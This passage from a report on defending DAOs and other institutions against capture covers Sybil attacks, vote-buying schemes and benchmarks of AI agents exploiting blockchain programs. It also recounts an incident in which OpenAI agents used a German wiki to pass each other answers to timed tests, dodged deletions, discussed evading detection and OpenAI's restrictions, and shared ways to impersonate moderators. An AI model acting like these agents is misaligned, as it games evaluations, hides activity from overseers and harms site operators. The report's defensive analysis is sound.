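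Small committees also have to assemble quickly. Aave's emergency guardian needs four of seven signatures to act. To test whether the signers were available, Aave planned a drill without telling them when it would happen. It also decided not to publish their identities, which makes them harder to threaten but prevents members from checking whether several of them work for the same company.

A simple calculation, not taken from a published study, shows the difficulty. Suppose each signer, independently of the others, has a 70% chance of responding within an hour and a 10% chance of being deceived or corrupted by an attacker.

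| Guardian | Signatures needed | Chance of acting within an hour | Chance that an attacker controls enough signers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonwell | 2 of 3 | 78% | 2.8% |
| Aave | 4 of 7 | 87% | 0.3% |
| ENS | 4 of 8 | 94% | 0.5% |
| Arbitrum | 9 of 12 | 49% | About 1 in 6 million |

Requiring more signatures from the same group makes a guardian harder to capture but slower to act. Arbitrum's high requirement is sensible because its council can rewrite programs, while ENS can accept a lower one because its council can only cancel. The last column is probably much too optimistic because signers use the same software, trust the same colleagues and read the same messages, so an attacker who deceives one may well deceive several.

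### Limits on the guardians

Supporters of guardians accept most of this and reply that a DAO can limit the damage. Cancelling a proposal leaves things as they were, and members can file it again if the guardian was wrong. A wrongful payment is much harder to reverse. This is a reason to separate the power to stop from the power to act, as ENS did. The argument is weaker when inaction is harmful. At Compound in 2021, a captured guardian that blocked the repair would have let the overpayments continue.

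Expiry dates prevent a guardian from becoming permanent by default, but somebody has to remember to renew the guardians that are still useful. The power of Compound's guardian to cancel proposals lapsed on 17 February 2025, and nobody proposed renewing it until 26 March, according to Compound's *Renew Proposal Guardian Role for the Community Multisig* (2025). Members then had to vote on the renewal, so for more than five weeks no guardian could have stopped a hostile proposal. The expiry date was public, so an attacker could have planned around it.

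By contrast, the guardian roles in Moonwell's sister operation on the Moonbeam blockchain would continue unless members chose to abolish them, which they could do after February 2023, according to Goverland (2022), a site that records DAO votes. This prevents the roles from lapsing by accident, but a hostile majority could vote to abolish the guardian first and then attack with a second vote. If abolition took effect only after several months, the guardian would have time to stop the second vote.

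A guardian also needs different members from the group it checks. Steem's witnesses could freeze Sun's tokens, but token holders elected the witnesses, so Sun's side voted them out. Arbitrum's token holders also elect its council, but only half of it at a time. Someone who suddenly gained a majority could replace six members at the first election and would need a second election to reach the nine required for emergency action. The delay from staggered elections gives a guardian some of the protection that a timelock gives a treasury.

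### Can a market replace the guardian?

Some DAOs want a market to decide instead of guardians or majorities. In futarchy, an idea from the economist Robin Hanson, traders bet on what a proposal would do, and the institution adopts it if the traders expect it to help. In the version that DAOs use, people trade the DAO's token in two conditional markets, one where trades count only if the proposal passes and one where they count only if it fails. The proposal passes if the token's price is higher in the first market by a set margin, such as 2%.

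Futarchy is attractive because an attacker can't win just by buying votes. Anyone who pushes the price too high should lose money to better-informed traders. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper*, a post on the Ethereum research forum, argues that this protection often fails.

In one example, someone proposes that the DAO pay their consulting firm $1 million for work the DAO doesn't need. Traders think a token would be worth $0.98 if the proposal passed and $1.00 if it failed. To get it approved, the proposer has to hold the price of tokens in the market for the proposal passing at $1.02, overpaying by $0.04 for each one bought. If other traders sell 10 million tokens, the proposer loses $400,000 on them but receives $1 million. Traders would have to sell 25 million tokens to eliminate the profit. Many holders won't sell, because they want to keep their tokens even if the DAO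 makes a slightly bad decision. If the proposal fails, the market cancels the trades, and the proposer loses only the cost of submitting it.

Threats can also distort the comparison. Suppose a company asks for a $500,000 grant in return for services worth $100,000, and threatens to harm the DAO if it refuses. The grant would reduce the token's value to $0.99, but because of the threat, refusing would reduce it to $0.965. The proposal now needs a price of only about $0.984, so it passes without any manipulation. The market prices correctly reflect that paying would cost the DAO less than refusing, but a DAO with a firm policy of never paying might not have been threatened.

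The post concludes that somebody has to reject threats, vague proposals and unenforceable promises before trading starts. It also suggests technical improvements, such as letting people who don't own the token bet against a proposal, and deciding some proposals at random so that traders have to judge their real effects. But it identifies no defence that stops all the attacks without human reviewers. Those reviewers could let their own harmful proposals through and block proposals meant to stop them.

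One forum commenter considers the problem more theoretical than practical. If a DAO approved a payment that wasted 1% of its value, traders would expect more such payments and might mark the token down by 5% or 10%, which would make the proposal much harder to pass. Another participant points out that each proposal faces the same test, so approving one does not make the next any easier to approve. Approving one might reveal that the DAO was already easy to exploit, but traders could have known that before.

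The disagreement is partly about how traders behave, and the post's figures can't show how often such attacks would succeed because they are invented examples. The argument about threats is harder to answer because it doesn't depend on traders making a mistake. Even if a market accurately estimates what will happen if the DAO refuses to pay, it can't commit the DAO to refusing.

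## Can identity requirements stop one agent from acting as many?

Identity checks limit how many votes one attacker can cast, while guardians and vetoes can stop a harmful decision after the votes are in. In a Sybil attack, one actor poses as many separate participants. The newcomer at the sailing club needed eleven real friends, but if the club had accepted members by email, he could have invented them. An AI agent could also give each invented member a history, a writing style and answers to the secretary's questions.

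Most DAOs avoid this problem by counting tokens. Feichtinger and colleagues explain that a blockchain shows only addresses, and that one person can create any number of them. If each token has one vote, splitting 100 tokens among 100 addresses adds no votes. But anyone with enough money can then buy a majority, as the attackers at BonkDAO and Neutron did. Votes can't be bought in this way if an institution counts people, but it then has to know which accounts belong to different people.

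Quadratic voting is a compromise between the two. A voter pays the square of the number of votes they want, so one vote costs 1 unit of money and ten votes cost 100. Rich voters can still buy influence, but each extra vote costs them more than the last. The system breaks down if voters can invent identities. Someone with 100 units gets 10 votes under one name, but with 100 false names they can spend 1 unit under each and get 100 votes. In general, a budget B split evenly among n identities buys

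votes = n × √(B/n) = √(nB)

so an attacker who quadruples the number of identities doubles the number of votes. In the version that Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues (2023), in *DAO Decentralization*, analyse, each voter's weight is the square root of the tokens they hold, which has the same weakness.

Porcelli (2026), in *Clear Human Web*, cites the computer scientist John Douceur's result that Sybil attacks, in which one actor poses as many, are always possible without a central authority that certifies identities. Towns use voter rolls to check who people are. Websites have long relied on puzzles, but Porcelli cites a program that passes every challenge in the widely used reCAPTCHAv2 with no more attempts than a person needs. A proof of personhood is meant to do better by showing that an account belongs to one distinct person, ideally without revealing who.

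### Four ways to prove personhood

| Method | What the person reveals | How an attacker could get extra identities |
|---|---|---|
| Government documents | Legal identity, at least to whoever checks the document | Forged documents or a corrupt issuer |
| Biometrics | Measurements of the body, such as an iris scan | Faked scans or a corrupt operator |
| Vouching by others | Who knows whom | False accounts that vouch for one another |
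| In-person events | Presence at a certain place and time | Dishonest organisers, or attending several events |

Identity documents have the advantage that governments already keep the registers. Remote checks are often the weak point. Many services ask for a selfie with a driving licence, and *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) warns that AI tools can produce a realistic fake of such a photo.

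In-person events rely on each person having only one body. *Democratic Voting in DAOs* (Ford, 2026) describes "pseudonym parties", at which people gather in a lobby before a deadline, the doors close, and each person receives one token on the way out. Nobody has to give a name. If many towns hold their parties at the same moment, nobody can attend two. But somebody trustworthy has to watch each door, and anyone who is ill or at work that day gets no token.

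Some services accept weaker evidence, such as a phone number or a paid subscription. Porcelli objects that each of these costs an attacker no more than an ordinary user. If one phone number is cheap enough for an ordinary user, an attacker who expects to steal a million dollars can afford a thousand.

World, formerly Worldcoin, is a privately run biometric system that scans people's irises with its own device. Porcelli reports that, by World's own count, it has verified about 18 million people, roughly 0.2% of the world's population. *TwoStepDemocracy* (2026) concludes that proof of personhood is not yet widespread. It also describes Human Passport, formerly Gitcoin Passport, which combines evidence such as online activity, biometrics and vouching.

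The European Union may soon offer a much larger system. EU law requires every member state to provide a free digital identity wallet, holding identity data that must be unique within that state. Someone entitled to wallets in two countries might therefore count twice. From 24 December 2026, any organisation that wants to request this data must register first. *TwoStepDemocracy* mentions a proposal to use the wallets for decentralised voting.

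### Personhood credentials

In 2024, Adler and 31 co-authors from OpenAI, Microsoft, universities and non-profit groups proposed a general design for personhood credentials, which are digital certificates that the holder is a real person. An issuer, which could be a tax office or a private organisation, gives each person at most one credential. The holder can then use it on many websites without revealing who they are.

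Suppose a forum allows only one account per person. The user's device sends the forum a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical demonstration that the user holds a valid credential, without revealing which one. The forum sees a pseudonym that stays the same on every visit but has no visible connection to the user's pseudonyms elsewhere. The forum can therefore refuse the same person a second account, or ban them, without learning their name. The credential's issuer can't see where anyone uses it, even if the issuer colludes with the forum.

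Adler and colleagues assumed that AI systems could not pass as people offline or break modern cryptography. The assumption about cryptography will need checking as AI systems get better at mathematics.

They also want several issuers to coexist, so that no single organisation decides who counts as a person. This is sensible for limiting spam, because a person with five credentials is far less of a nuisance than a program with a million accounts. It is less suitable for voting, because if a DAO accepted five issuers, one person could cast five votes while someone with access to only one issuer could cast one.

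The proposal has led to more research, but Porcelli classes it as a concept and framework that has not been deployed. *Personhood Credentials* (2025) interviewed 23 people in the United States, the EU and the UK about such credentials. Because 87% of them had a bachelor's degree and 65% had a background in technology, the interviews provide little evidence about the people such a system would be most likely to exclude.

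Porcelli's own design builds on the EU wallet. An issuer checks the wallet once and gives its owner a limited number of single-use tokens, which the issuer signs without seeing. The owner's browser uses one token at each website, which reveals to the website only that the token is valid. The issuer can't yet enforce the limit, because the wallets do not restrict a person to one pseudonym per issuer.

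### Who is making the decision?

The most serious limitation is that a credential can prove a person exists without proving that they decide how to vote. Idena, a blockchain that gave each verified person one identity, ran into this problem between 2019 and 2022. Its members proved they were human by solving online puzzles at the same time, within two minutes. According to Ford, the puzzles seemed to keep bots out. But a few operators ran pools that paid real people to solve the puzzles and then controlled their accounts, and these pools increasingly dominated the network.

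A similar attack on a DAO could be cheap if few members vote. At Compound, 57 addresses voted on the disputed $24 million grant. If each address had belonged to one verified person with one vote, an attacker could have outvoted them all by hiring 58 people, which would have cost $5,800 at an assumed $100 each. The sailing club already gave each person one vote, and eleven friends were enough to empty its repair fund. Giving each person one vote protects an institution much better when thousands of people vote.

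The buyer may not need to hire anyone for long. *Scarcity Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that systems like World's limit numbers only as far as people can't resell or share their credentials and automated agents can't generate them. Where one credential can open many accounts, Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" in which people verify accounts and then hand them to AI systems. They suggest regular re-authentication and a limit on accounts per credential. These measures make a rented identity less useful, but its owner can repeat the check for another fee.

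People may also hand their vote to an agent for good reasons. The governance platform Event Horizon issues passes that each carry one vote and include an AI agent. Colebrander and Nave report in *An Analysis of the Role of Vote Buying in DAO Governance* that the agent can explain proposals to the pass holder or vote alone, following preferences set in advance. There were 200 passes when they wrote. A majority of the passes used in a vote decides how the platform casts all the tokens that other people have delegated to it, so if only 20 passes are used, 11 are enough.

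Suppose 10,000 verified people use the same assistant and accept whatever it recommends. Anyone who can influence the assistant can then influence 10,000 votes. An identity check can't detect this, because every identity is genuine and nobody has broken a rule. The institution could ask members to vote in person or to declare that they used an agent, but it would be hard to enforce the declaration. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that a website may struggle to tell whether an agent has taken over an account after the user signs up, though they mention activity at all hours as one clue.

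### Hidden markets for votes

*On-Chain Vote Buying and the Rise of Dark DAOs* (Philip Daian and three co-authors, Hacking Distributed, 2018) gives three reasons why buying votes in an ordinary election is difficult. It is usually a crime, the secret ballot lets a voter take the money and vote the other way, and a voter who does as asked can't be sure of being paid. On a blockchain, the buyer can hide behind a pseudonym, votes are often public, and a program can guarantee the payment.

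Some DAOs already have open vote markets. LobbyFi lets token holders lend it their votes, which it sells one proposal at a time. When Colebrander and Nave wrote, holders had lent it about 19 million ARB, Arbitrum's governance token. For proposals with an obvious beneficiary, LobbyFi usually charged about 1% of the expected gain, so someone seeking a $1 million grant would pay around $10,000 for the whole block of votes. LobbyFi's team says it refuses to sell votes on proposals it considers harmful and votes against them by default, so buyers who want to rob a DAO would need a market that doesn't screen proposals.

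Daian and his co-authors called such a market a Dark DAO, an automated cartel that buys votes in secret. Austgen and colleagues built the first working prototype, which could buy votes on Snapshot, a website where many DAOs hold free online polls. It relies on trusted hardware, a sealed part of a computer chip that can prove which program it is running and whose secrets even the computer's owner can't read. The scheme works as follows:

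1. The voter creates an account inside the trusted hardware. The hardware holds the account's secret key, so the voter never sees it.
2. The buyer deposits money and specifies a vote. If the voter accepts, the program pays them and gives the buyer the right to use the key for that vote only.
3. The buyer casts the vote. The voter can still use the account for everything else, but can't vote differently.

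The account looks like any other to everyone else. At October 2023 prices, a voter would have paid about a third of a cent in fees to set up the account and sell one vote.

The method works just as well when each person has one vote, because the hardware can hold a personhood credential instead of a key to tokens. It can also defeat quadratic voting even if every identity is real. In an example from Austgen and colleagues, someone with 256 tokens would normally have a voting weight of 16, the square root of 256. If they keep 4 tokens and lend 4 to each of 63 bribed voters, the 64 accounts have a weight of 2 each, or 128 in total. The program ensures that the voters return the tokens afterwards.

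The bribes could be small. Austgen and colleagues describe a scheme in which the buyer pays a large bribe only to a voter who changes the result. Suppose a proposal would cost each of 1,001 voters $100. A buyer promises $1 to everyone who votes yes, plus $100 to anyone whose vote is decisive. Whatever the others do, each voter is a dollar better off accepting. If they all accept, the proposal passes by 1,001 votes to none, so no vote is decisive. The buyer then pays only $1,001 for a decision that costs the voters $100,100. This assumes that voters care only about money and can't agree to refuse together. They also have to trust the promise, but the Dark DAO removes that obstacle.

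Feichtinger and colleagues knew of no active Dark DAO in 2024. That is weak evidence that none existed, since Dark DAOs are designed to be secret. Attackers also might not need one. Austgen and colleagues note that a few large holders control most DAOs, so an attacker can bribe those few directly. In the captures of 2026, the attackers could buy enough tokens on the open market. If DAOs began counting people instead of tokens, attackers would lose that option and have more reason to buy votes secretly.

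### Making bought votes unreliable

One defence is to make voters prove that they know their own key, which Austgen and colleagues call a proof of complete knowledge. A voter whose key is locked inside a Dark DAO would fail the test, and a voter who has seen the key can keep a copy and use it to cheat the buyer. The proof may need trusted hardware, for instance in the voter's phone. Hacking Distributed argued in 2018 that when voters create their own keys, more trusted hardware was the only defence against this kind of vote buying.

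Ford favours giving each voter fake credentials as well as a real one. At a supervised event, the voter enters a private booth and prints both kinds on paper. All of them appear to work, but only votes cast with the real one count. The voter knows which is real from the order the machine printed them in, but can't prove it to anyone later. A voter under pressure from an employer or spouse can hand over a fake, and a vote buyer can't tell whether the credential they paid for is real.

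In a user study that Ford reports, 96% of participants understood the fake credentials and 76% made at least one. Only 53% said they would make one in real life, but that might be enough to ruin the market for votes, because buyers would expect many of the votes on sale to be worthless. In the same study, 26% had experienced voter coercion or knew someone who had. But fake credentials don't stop a voter from giving the real one to an agent they trust.

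Daian and his co-authors recommended treating blockchain votes as signals rather than binding decisions. Someone else would then decide, which brings back the problem of choosing and checking a guardian.

### Registering the agents

Another approach is to give each agent an identifier that can be traced to a responsible person or company, much as a number plate can be traced to a car's owner. This kind of registration allows sanctions because a regulator or an injured party can find out who is responsible, whereas proof of personhood limits how many participants one human can appear to be.

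Requiring each agent to have an identifier does little to limit how many agents one operator can run. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) presents a registration system with a proof that outsiders can't impersonate a registered agent. The proof does not cover an operator who registers thousands of new agents, each with its own valid identifier, so the system relies on registration costs to discourage this. Those costs would have to be high to deter someone who expected to gain control of a treasury.

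Evidence from a working registry is discouraging. ERC-8004 is a standard for registering AI agents on Ethereum and similar blockchains and publishing feedback about them. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) flagged more than 90% of the feedback on two of these blockchains, Base and BSC, as coming from Sybil attacks. On Base, 770 records purportedly included proof that the reviewer had paid the agent, which should have made them more credible, but the study flagged 713 of those too. Its detection method may have flagged some honest records.

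Institutions can't simply apply personhood checks to agents. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) points out that an agent has no body to check and that copying one costs almost nothing. No current standard guarantees that two agents are independent. An institution that wants to count agents' votes therefore has to count the people behind them.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends combining the two systems. Each person would have at most one root credential, and each agent would carry a link to its owner, so others could see when several agents shared an owner. A company could still run 500 agents, but if all 500 objected to a planning application, the council would know to count them as one objector. Personhood credentials could show this link without giving the owner's name. The council could then ignore or suspend the agents, but it would need a registered name to fine the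 owner or take the owner to court.

Registration fails when somebody uses a false or stolen name. If somebody sends comments in the names of real residents, for example, the register would lead investigators to innocent people.

Almeida, Filgueiras and Mendonça (2026), in *Governing AI Agents with Democratic ‘Algorithmic Institutions’*, object that identity, registration and licensing systems for agents add another layer of automated control and leave less room for human judgement. They want people to set and record each agent's goals and carry out the audits. Their objection is a fair warning against letting software decide whom to exclude. But they also want people to be able to trace an agent's actions to a responsible human, which is difficult without some kind of identifier.

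### Exclusion, privacy and anonymous speech

Any identity requirement excludes people who can't meet it. Adler and colleagues cite estimates that 850 million people have no official identity document and that 3.3 billion have no official digital identity for online transactions. Refugees may find documents especially hard to get or keep. Supporters reply that personhood credentials could be easier to obtain than existing digital identities, and that websites could make them optional. Making them optional works for a forum that gives verified users a badge, but not for a vote, where people without a credential would have no say.

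Privacy depends on how the identity check is designed. If a person shows the data in an EU wallet directly to several websites, the websites can compare records and recognise the same person. Porcelli also cites research on US states that require age checks, where a single company serves more than 60% of the websites that verify visitors. That company often asks for face photos, government documents and the name of the site. Zero-knowledge proofs and blindly signed tokens avoid most of these problems, but a website can still see a visitor's network address. A dishonest website could also ask users to upload their documents again by pretending that a credential needs renewing.

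Critics also worry about people who need to speak anonymously. The US Supreme Court has called anonymous speech "an honorable tradition of advocacy and of dissent". A well-designed credential hides the speaker's name, but dissidents may reasonably doubt that it does, especially if their own government issues it. A hostile government could deny them a credential, and readers might dismiss anything posted without one. Adler and colleagues reply that without personhood credentials, websites and governments may respond to AI-driven deception by demanding people's real names, which would be worse for anonymity.

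The issuer could also capture an institution. If it secretly created 10,000 credentials for people who don't exist, it could win almost any vote that relied on those credentials. Privacy protections would make this harder to detect, because nobody could trace a suspicious vote to a person and check that the person was real. Adler and colleagues recommend independent audits and a choice of issuers. An auditor could compare the number of credentials with the number of people who enrolled, but a choice of issuers again lets some people vote more than once.

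## What have AI agents already done to slow institutions?

So far, delays, guardians and identity checks have mostly had to stop people using scripts rather than AI agents. The evidence about AI agents comes from simulated thefts on copies of blockchains, a German wiki that agents filled with messages in 2026 and, less certainly, a flood of emails to a Californian regulator.

### Simulated thefts

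In December 2025 Xiao, Killian and colleagues, working with the AI company Anthropic, published SCONE-bench, which tests whether AI agents can steal from blockchain programs. It uses 405 programs that attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. For each one, the researchers made a private copy of the blockchain, so that no real money was at risk, and gave an agent the program's source code, a million units of that blockchain's currency and one hour. The agent had to find a flaw and write a script that used it to gain at least 0.1 units.

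Ten AI models, given eight attempts at each program, together exploited 207 of the 405 and took a simulated $550 million. Some of the models may have seen reports of the thefts in their training data, so the researchers looked separately at 34 programs that attackers had exploited after that data ended. Three models broke into 19 of these, worth up to $4.6 million, although two flaws accounted for 92% of that sum.

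These agents still had an advantage over a real thief, who doesn't know in advance which programs have a flaw. In October 2025 the researchers ran OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 on copies of 2,849 recent programs with no known flaws. Both models found two new flaws, together worth $3,694. Running GPT-5 on all the programs cost $3,476, so a thief using it would have made $218.

The researchers wrote to the developers of one of the two flawed programs and got no reply. An anonymous volunteer eventually rescued the money. The researchers found no way to contact the developer of the other program. Four days after the agents discovered its flaw, a real attacker found it independently and took about $1,000.

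Newer models do much better. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the programs hit in 12 thefts reported since the start of 2026. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had held back from general release, exploited all 12 programs and took a simulated $35 million. The next-best model took about $20 million. Cheng and colleagues estimated that the sum Anthropic's latest models could take was doubling every 0.7 months. That rate is uncertain, because a few large programs dominate the totals and a model that exploits one more of them can jump far ahead, but the perfect score is harder to discount. In May 2026, the team expected models this capable to be widely available within six to twelve months.

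### Has an agent captured a DAO?

All these simulated thefts tested skill at exploiting code. SCONE-bench's private blockchains have no voters who could notice a proposal, raise the alarm or vote against it. The benchmark also excludes thefts that depended on deceiving people or stealing their keys. An agent's score therefore shows little about whether it could pass a proposal that people were trying to block.

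But most of the 2026 captures required less coding skill than these tests do. An agent that can find an unknown flaw in a program could probably spot an unattended vote and copy a routine proposal, as Term's attacker did. The tests don't measure whether it could carry out the whole plan against people who might object.

Searching for a target would also be cheap. GPT-5's runs on the 2,849 programs cost $1.22 each on average. At that price, an agent could examine all roughly 12,000 DAOs that ForkLog counted for under $15,000, which is less than the attacker at Neutron spent on tokens. The cost might be several times higher, since judging a DAO's rules and voting habits takes more work than reading one program. Even so, a small DAO could no longer rely on being unknown to attackers.

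No published report attributes the capture of a DAO to an AI agent, even in the Neutron case, where the proposal's title mentioned one. This is weak evidence that agents have played no part. A blockchain records which account sent a transaction, but not whether a person, a script or an agent composed it. An attacker could also have asked an AI model to find a target or write the code, then done the rest by hand. Proof would probably have to come from outside the blockchain, such as from a confession or an AI company's records of what its models did.

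Some agents already vote in DAOs with their owners' permission. Event Horizon's pass holders, for example, can let their agents vote. *DAO-AI* (2025) tested an AI voter on more than 3,000 past proposals from large DAOs and found that its choices agreed closely with the actual results. This suggests that an agent could handle routine votes for a busy member. It is weaker evidence that an agent would catch an attack, because a voter can agree with almost every past result and still approve the one proposal that hides a theft, as members did at Tornado Cash.

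### The overrun wiki

DseWiki is a German-language wiki for software developers that anyone could edit until September 2026. Its users had written 2,640 pages since 2001, but most had long since left. ICTbusiness' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub* reports only about 20 edits in the previous decade. Helmut Leitner, a retired software developer in Austria, hosts it, and a moderator looks after the pages.

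On 24 May 2026, lists of links began to appear on the wiki. The moderator noticed them on 2 June and removed them as spam, according to a timeline in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026). Activity rose sharply on 16 June, and over the next week agents made about 13,000 edits, an average of more than one a minute.

*Wie OpenAIs Agenten ein Grazer Wiki übernahmen* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the moderator spent every evening for weeks deleting pages by hand. At best this removed about 100 pages a day, while the agents added about 400, so each day of agent activity left the moderator with another three evenings of work. The agents also replaced the front page with a list of links nine times, and it had to be restored each time.

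The agents also adjusted to the deletions. The moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, so on 19 June one agent warned the others that a "deletion sweep appears active alphabetically" and pointed them to a backup page with a title beginning "ZZZ", which the moderator would reach last. A human spammer could have thought of this too, but would usually have given up on a site with no readers, whereas the agents didn't need readers for what they were using the wiki to do.

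The agents were using the wiki to pass each other answers. They were working on timed research questions, such as finding a wage figure in US census data. The time limit was generous at first but fell to as little as 13 seconds in later rounds. Later groups of agents received the same questions as earlier ones, so an agent that found a predecessor's answer on the wiki could reply immediately. In some posts, agents also discussed how to avoid detection and get around OpenAI's restrictions.

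In late August, researchers led by Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, found the posts while searching the internet for unauthorised agent activity. Published counts of the posts differ in scope. Cornelißen explains that the researchers' total of about 18,000 covers six wikis between 11 May and 2 July, though ICTbusiness attributes all of them to DseWiki. The researchers' released data contains 13,403 edits to DseWiki. Altogether the agents created about 4,584 pages, nearly twice as many as people had written there in 25 years.

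The posts carried 3,700 different names, according to *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki*, an Ars Technica article. The agents chose their own names and one agent could have used several, so there may not have been 3,700 agents. The moderator faced the same uncertainty as a DAO trying to count people by their addresses.

The evidence that these were OpenAI's agents is strong. OpenAI later acknowledged the incident, and Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that the company called it an example of misalignment, meaning that the AI had failed to follow human intentions. The European Commission also confirmed that OpenAI had sent it an incident report. Seetharaman and Satter report in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* that about half of the agents used names suggesting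 a connection with the company, such as "OpenAIResearcher", though a prankster could have chosen those names. According to ICTbusiness, 98.5% of the edits came from Microsoft's Azure cloud service, which OpenAI sometimes uses but which has many other customers.

### What stopped the agents?

The agents continued despite the moderator's deletions. Their activity fell to zero on 22 June, apart from a last burst on another topic on 1 and 2 July. Nolan reports that the activity stopped abruptly after visits to the wiki from web addresses linked to OpenAI. The researchers inferred that OpenAI's staff had found out what the agents were doing and shut them down. That is the most likely explanation, but OpenAI's public statement did not say when the company had learned of the activity.

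OpenAI, which ran the agents, was therefore probably DseWiki's most effective protector. Nothing published suggests that the moderator knew which company to ask for help. OpenAI did not explain itself afterwards. Two people familiar with the matter told Seetharaman and Satter that OpenAI officials had known for weeks and kept quiet. In September, Leitner said that OpenAI still had not contacted him.

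On 4 September, the day the story became public, Leitner posted a notice on the wiki saying that, because of the agents, anyone who wanted to edit would now need a password, which he would give out on request. He now had to review each editor rather than each edit, which is far less work for one person. The rule does little harm at a wiki with two edits a year, but a busy wiki that depends on passing strangers to correct mistakes would lose many of those corrections.

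### Was the wiki captured?

A wiki edit usually takes effect immediately and stands unless someone reverses it. Like the opt-out vote at Term, this rule protects the institution only if someone keeps watch. The agents also produced far more than the wiki could review. In both respects, DseWiki looks like the captures described earlier.

But the agents gained no control over the wiki's decisions and mostly did not seek any. They used the wiki to leave messages and showed no interest in what it taught about software or who ran it. Throughout, the moderator could delete pages and Leitner could change the rules. The effect was similar to strangers covering the sailing club's noticeboard with notes to each other, so that members could still vote on the repair fund but would struggle to find the motion.

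According to the Ars Technica article, agents also used some of the posts to share possible ways to attack the website and impersonate its moderators. Lukasz Olejnik, a research fellow at King's College London, told Seetharaman and Satter that the attempts to tamper with the site amounted to hacking. OpenAI disputed this characterization. If an agent had taken over the moderator's account, that would have been a break-in. Other OpenAI agents did break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, in July.

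"Capture" is therefore too strong a word for what happened at DseWiki, though the distinction would have made little difference to the moderator. A DAO can deter an attacker who wants its treasury by making votes expensive or the treasury hard to reach. Neither measure would deter agents that only need somewhere to write. An institution that looks too poor or obscure to attack can still be useful to them, perhaps more so if nobody is paying attention.

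### Other sites

DseWiki was the worst case investigators found, but not the only one. In *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, Satter and Seetharaman compared the work of six individuals and groups. Everyone they spoke to agreed that the agents had used more than ten other sites, though one researcher counted 18 and Von Arx's group counted 23. The sites included a chemistry wiki that a Massachusetts teacher had set up in 2008 and link shorteners run by two universities. Cormac Slade Byrd, one of Von Arx's colleagues, told Fortune (2026) that the new findings showed activity before and after the period in the original report.

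Most of these traces are small. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes a volunteer group that linked at least 14 sites to likely agent activity, often based on only a few posts. Many of the finds lack independent confirmation, and most of the sites have not been traced to a particular company. Satter and Seetharaman judged the behaviour closer to spam than to hacking.

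Wikipedia is better defended than DseWiki. It permits automated editing only if the operator discloses the bot and community editors approve it. In October 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, said that OpenAI's agents had tried to edit its pages without disclosure or approval (Greig 2026, *Wikimedia Foundation*). The edits were not published. Agents also tried and failed to misuse the foundation's note-taking tool, and they may have contributed to disruptions of its sites earlier in the year.

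Wikipedia's rule depends on somebody asking for permission. That works reasonably well when a person writes a bot to fix spelling and wants the community's goodwill. It works much less well if the operator doesn't know that its agents are editing, because then nobody will request permission. The foundation could detect and block such agents, but it would have to do so without the operator's help.

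### 20,000 emails about gas heaters

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In 2025 it considered rules to shift home heating sales from gas appliances towards electric heat pumps. Manufacturers would have had to make electric models 30% of their heater sales by 2027 and 90% by 2036, and pay a fee of $50 to $500 on each gas appliance. The agency estimated that the rules would prevent about 2,500 deaths and save $25 billion in health costs by 2053.

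The agency received more than 20,000 comments opposing the rules, while most of its agenda items attract fewer than ten. In June 2025 the board rejected the rules, seven to five.

The emails came through CiviClick, a company that sells software for advocacy campaigns. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired the company to generate opposition. Klink is a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of SoCalGas, the region's main gas supplier. In a sponsored magazine article that August, he said CiviClick had guaranteed its results and met its targets early in two rounds of emails. He said the agency's staff were "not used to getting tens of thousands of emails".

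Organising 20,000 people to write to a regulator is ordinary lobbying, even if they all use the same template and a gas company benefits. The emails would be deceptive if the people named on them had not agreed to send them. Some looked odd. One thanked Wayne Nastri, the agency's executive officer, for opposing a rule that his agency had written. Several came from a single CiviClick address but appeared to be from different people.

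The agency contacted 172 of the people whose names were on the comments. Five replied: two confirmed that they had written their comments, and three said they knew nothing about them. The agency rightly concluded that this was too little evidence to judge the whole batch. Even if the five were a random sample, the share of people who had not written their comments could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The five may also have been atypical, because people who discover that a stranger has used their name have a good reason to reply.

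Three denials out of 172 give a rough minimum. If the 172 were typical and everyone who didn't reply had really written, about 350 of the 20,000 emails would still have been sent without the named person's knowledge. That would be serious, though it would leave plenty of genuine opposition.

CiviClick had also faced questions in North Carolina, where two county commissioners answered emails supporting a gas pipeline and then learned that the constituents named on them hadn't sent them. In the San Francisco Bay Area, ten people denied sending comments against air-quality rules in a campaign run by a different company, Speak4. These cases make the complaints in Los Angeles more credible, but they can't show how many of the emails there were false.

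### Was it AI, and did it change the vote?

The emails may not have involved AI. CiviClick has advertised itself as an "AI-powered" advocacy platform, and the Los Angeles Times, which uncovered the campaign, initially suggested that the company had used AI for it. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, denied this but confirmed that the company offers clients AI tools to personalise messages. Dylan Plummer, a campaigner for the environmental group Sierra Club, told Takemura that he doubted the denial and that it made a formal investigation more important.

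Even if the company used AI to vary the wording, this would not be a case of autonomous agents, because people chose the target, the message and the timing, and paid for a certain volume of email. It also matters little to the residents who say they never wrote whether a language model or a template produced the emails sent under their names.

The evidence that the emails decided the vote is weaker. The Los Angeles Times reported that they "almost certainly" influenced the board, and Klink said the platform had made the ultimate difference. But he was speaking in a sponsored article about a product he had used, and he had an interest in presenting his campaign as a success.

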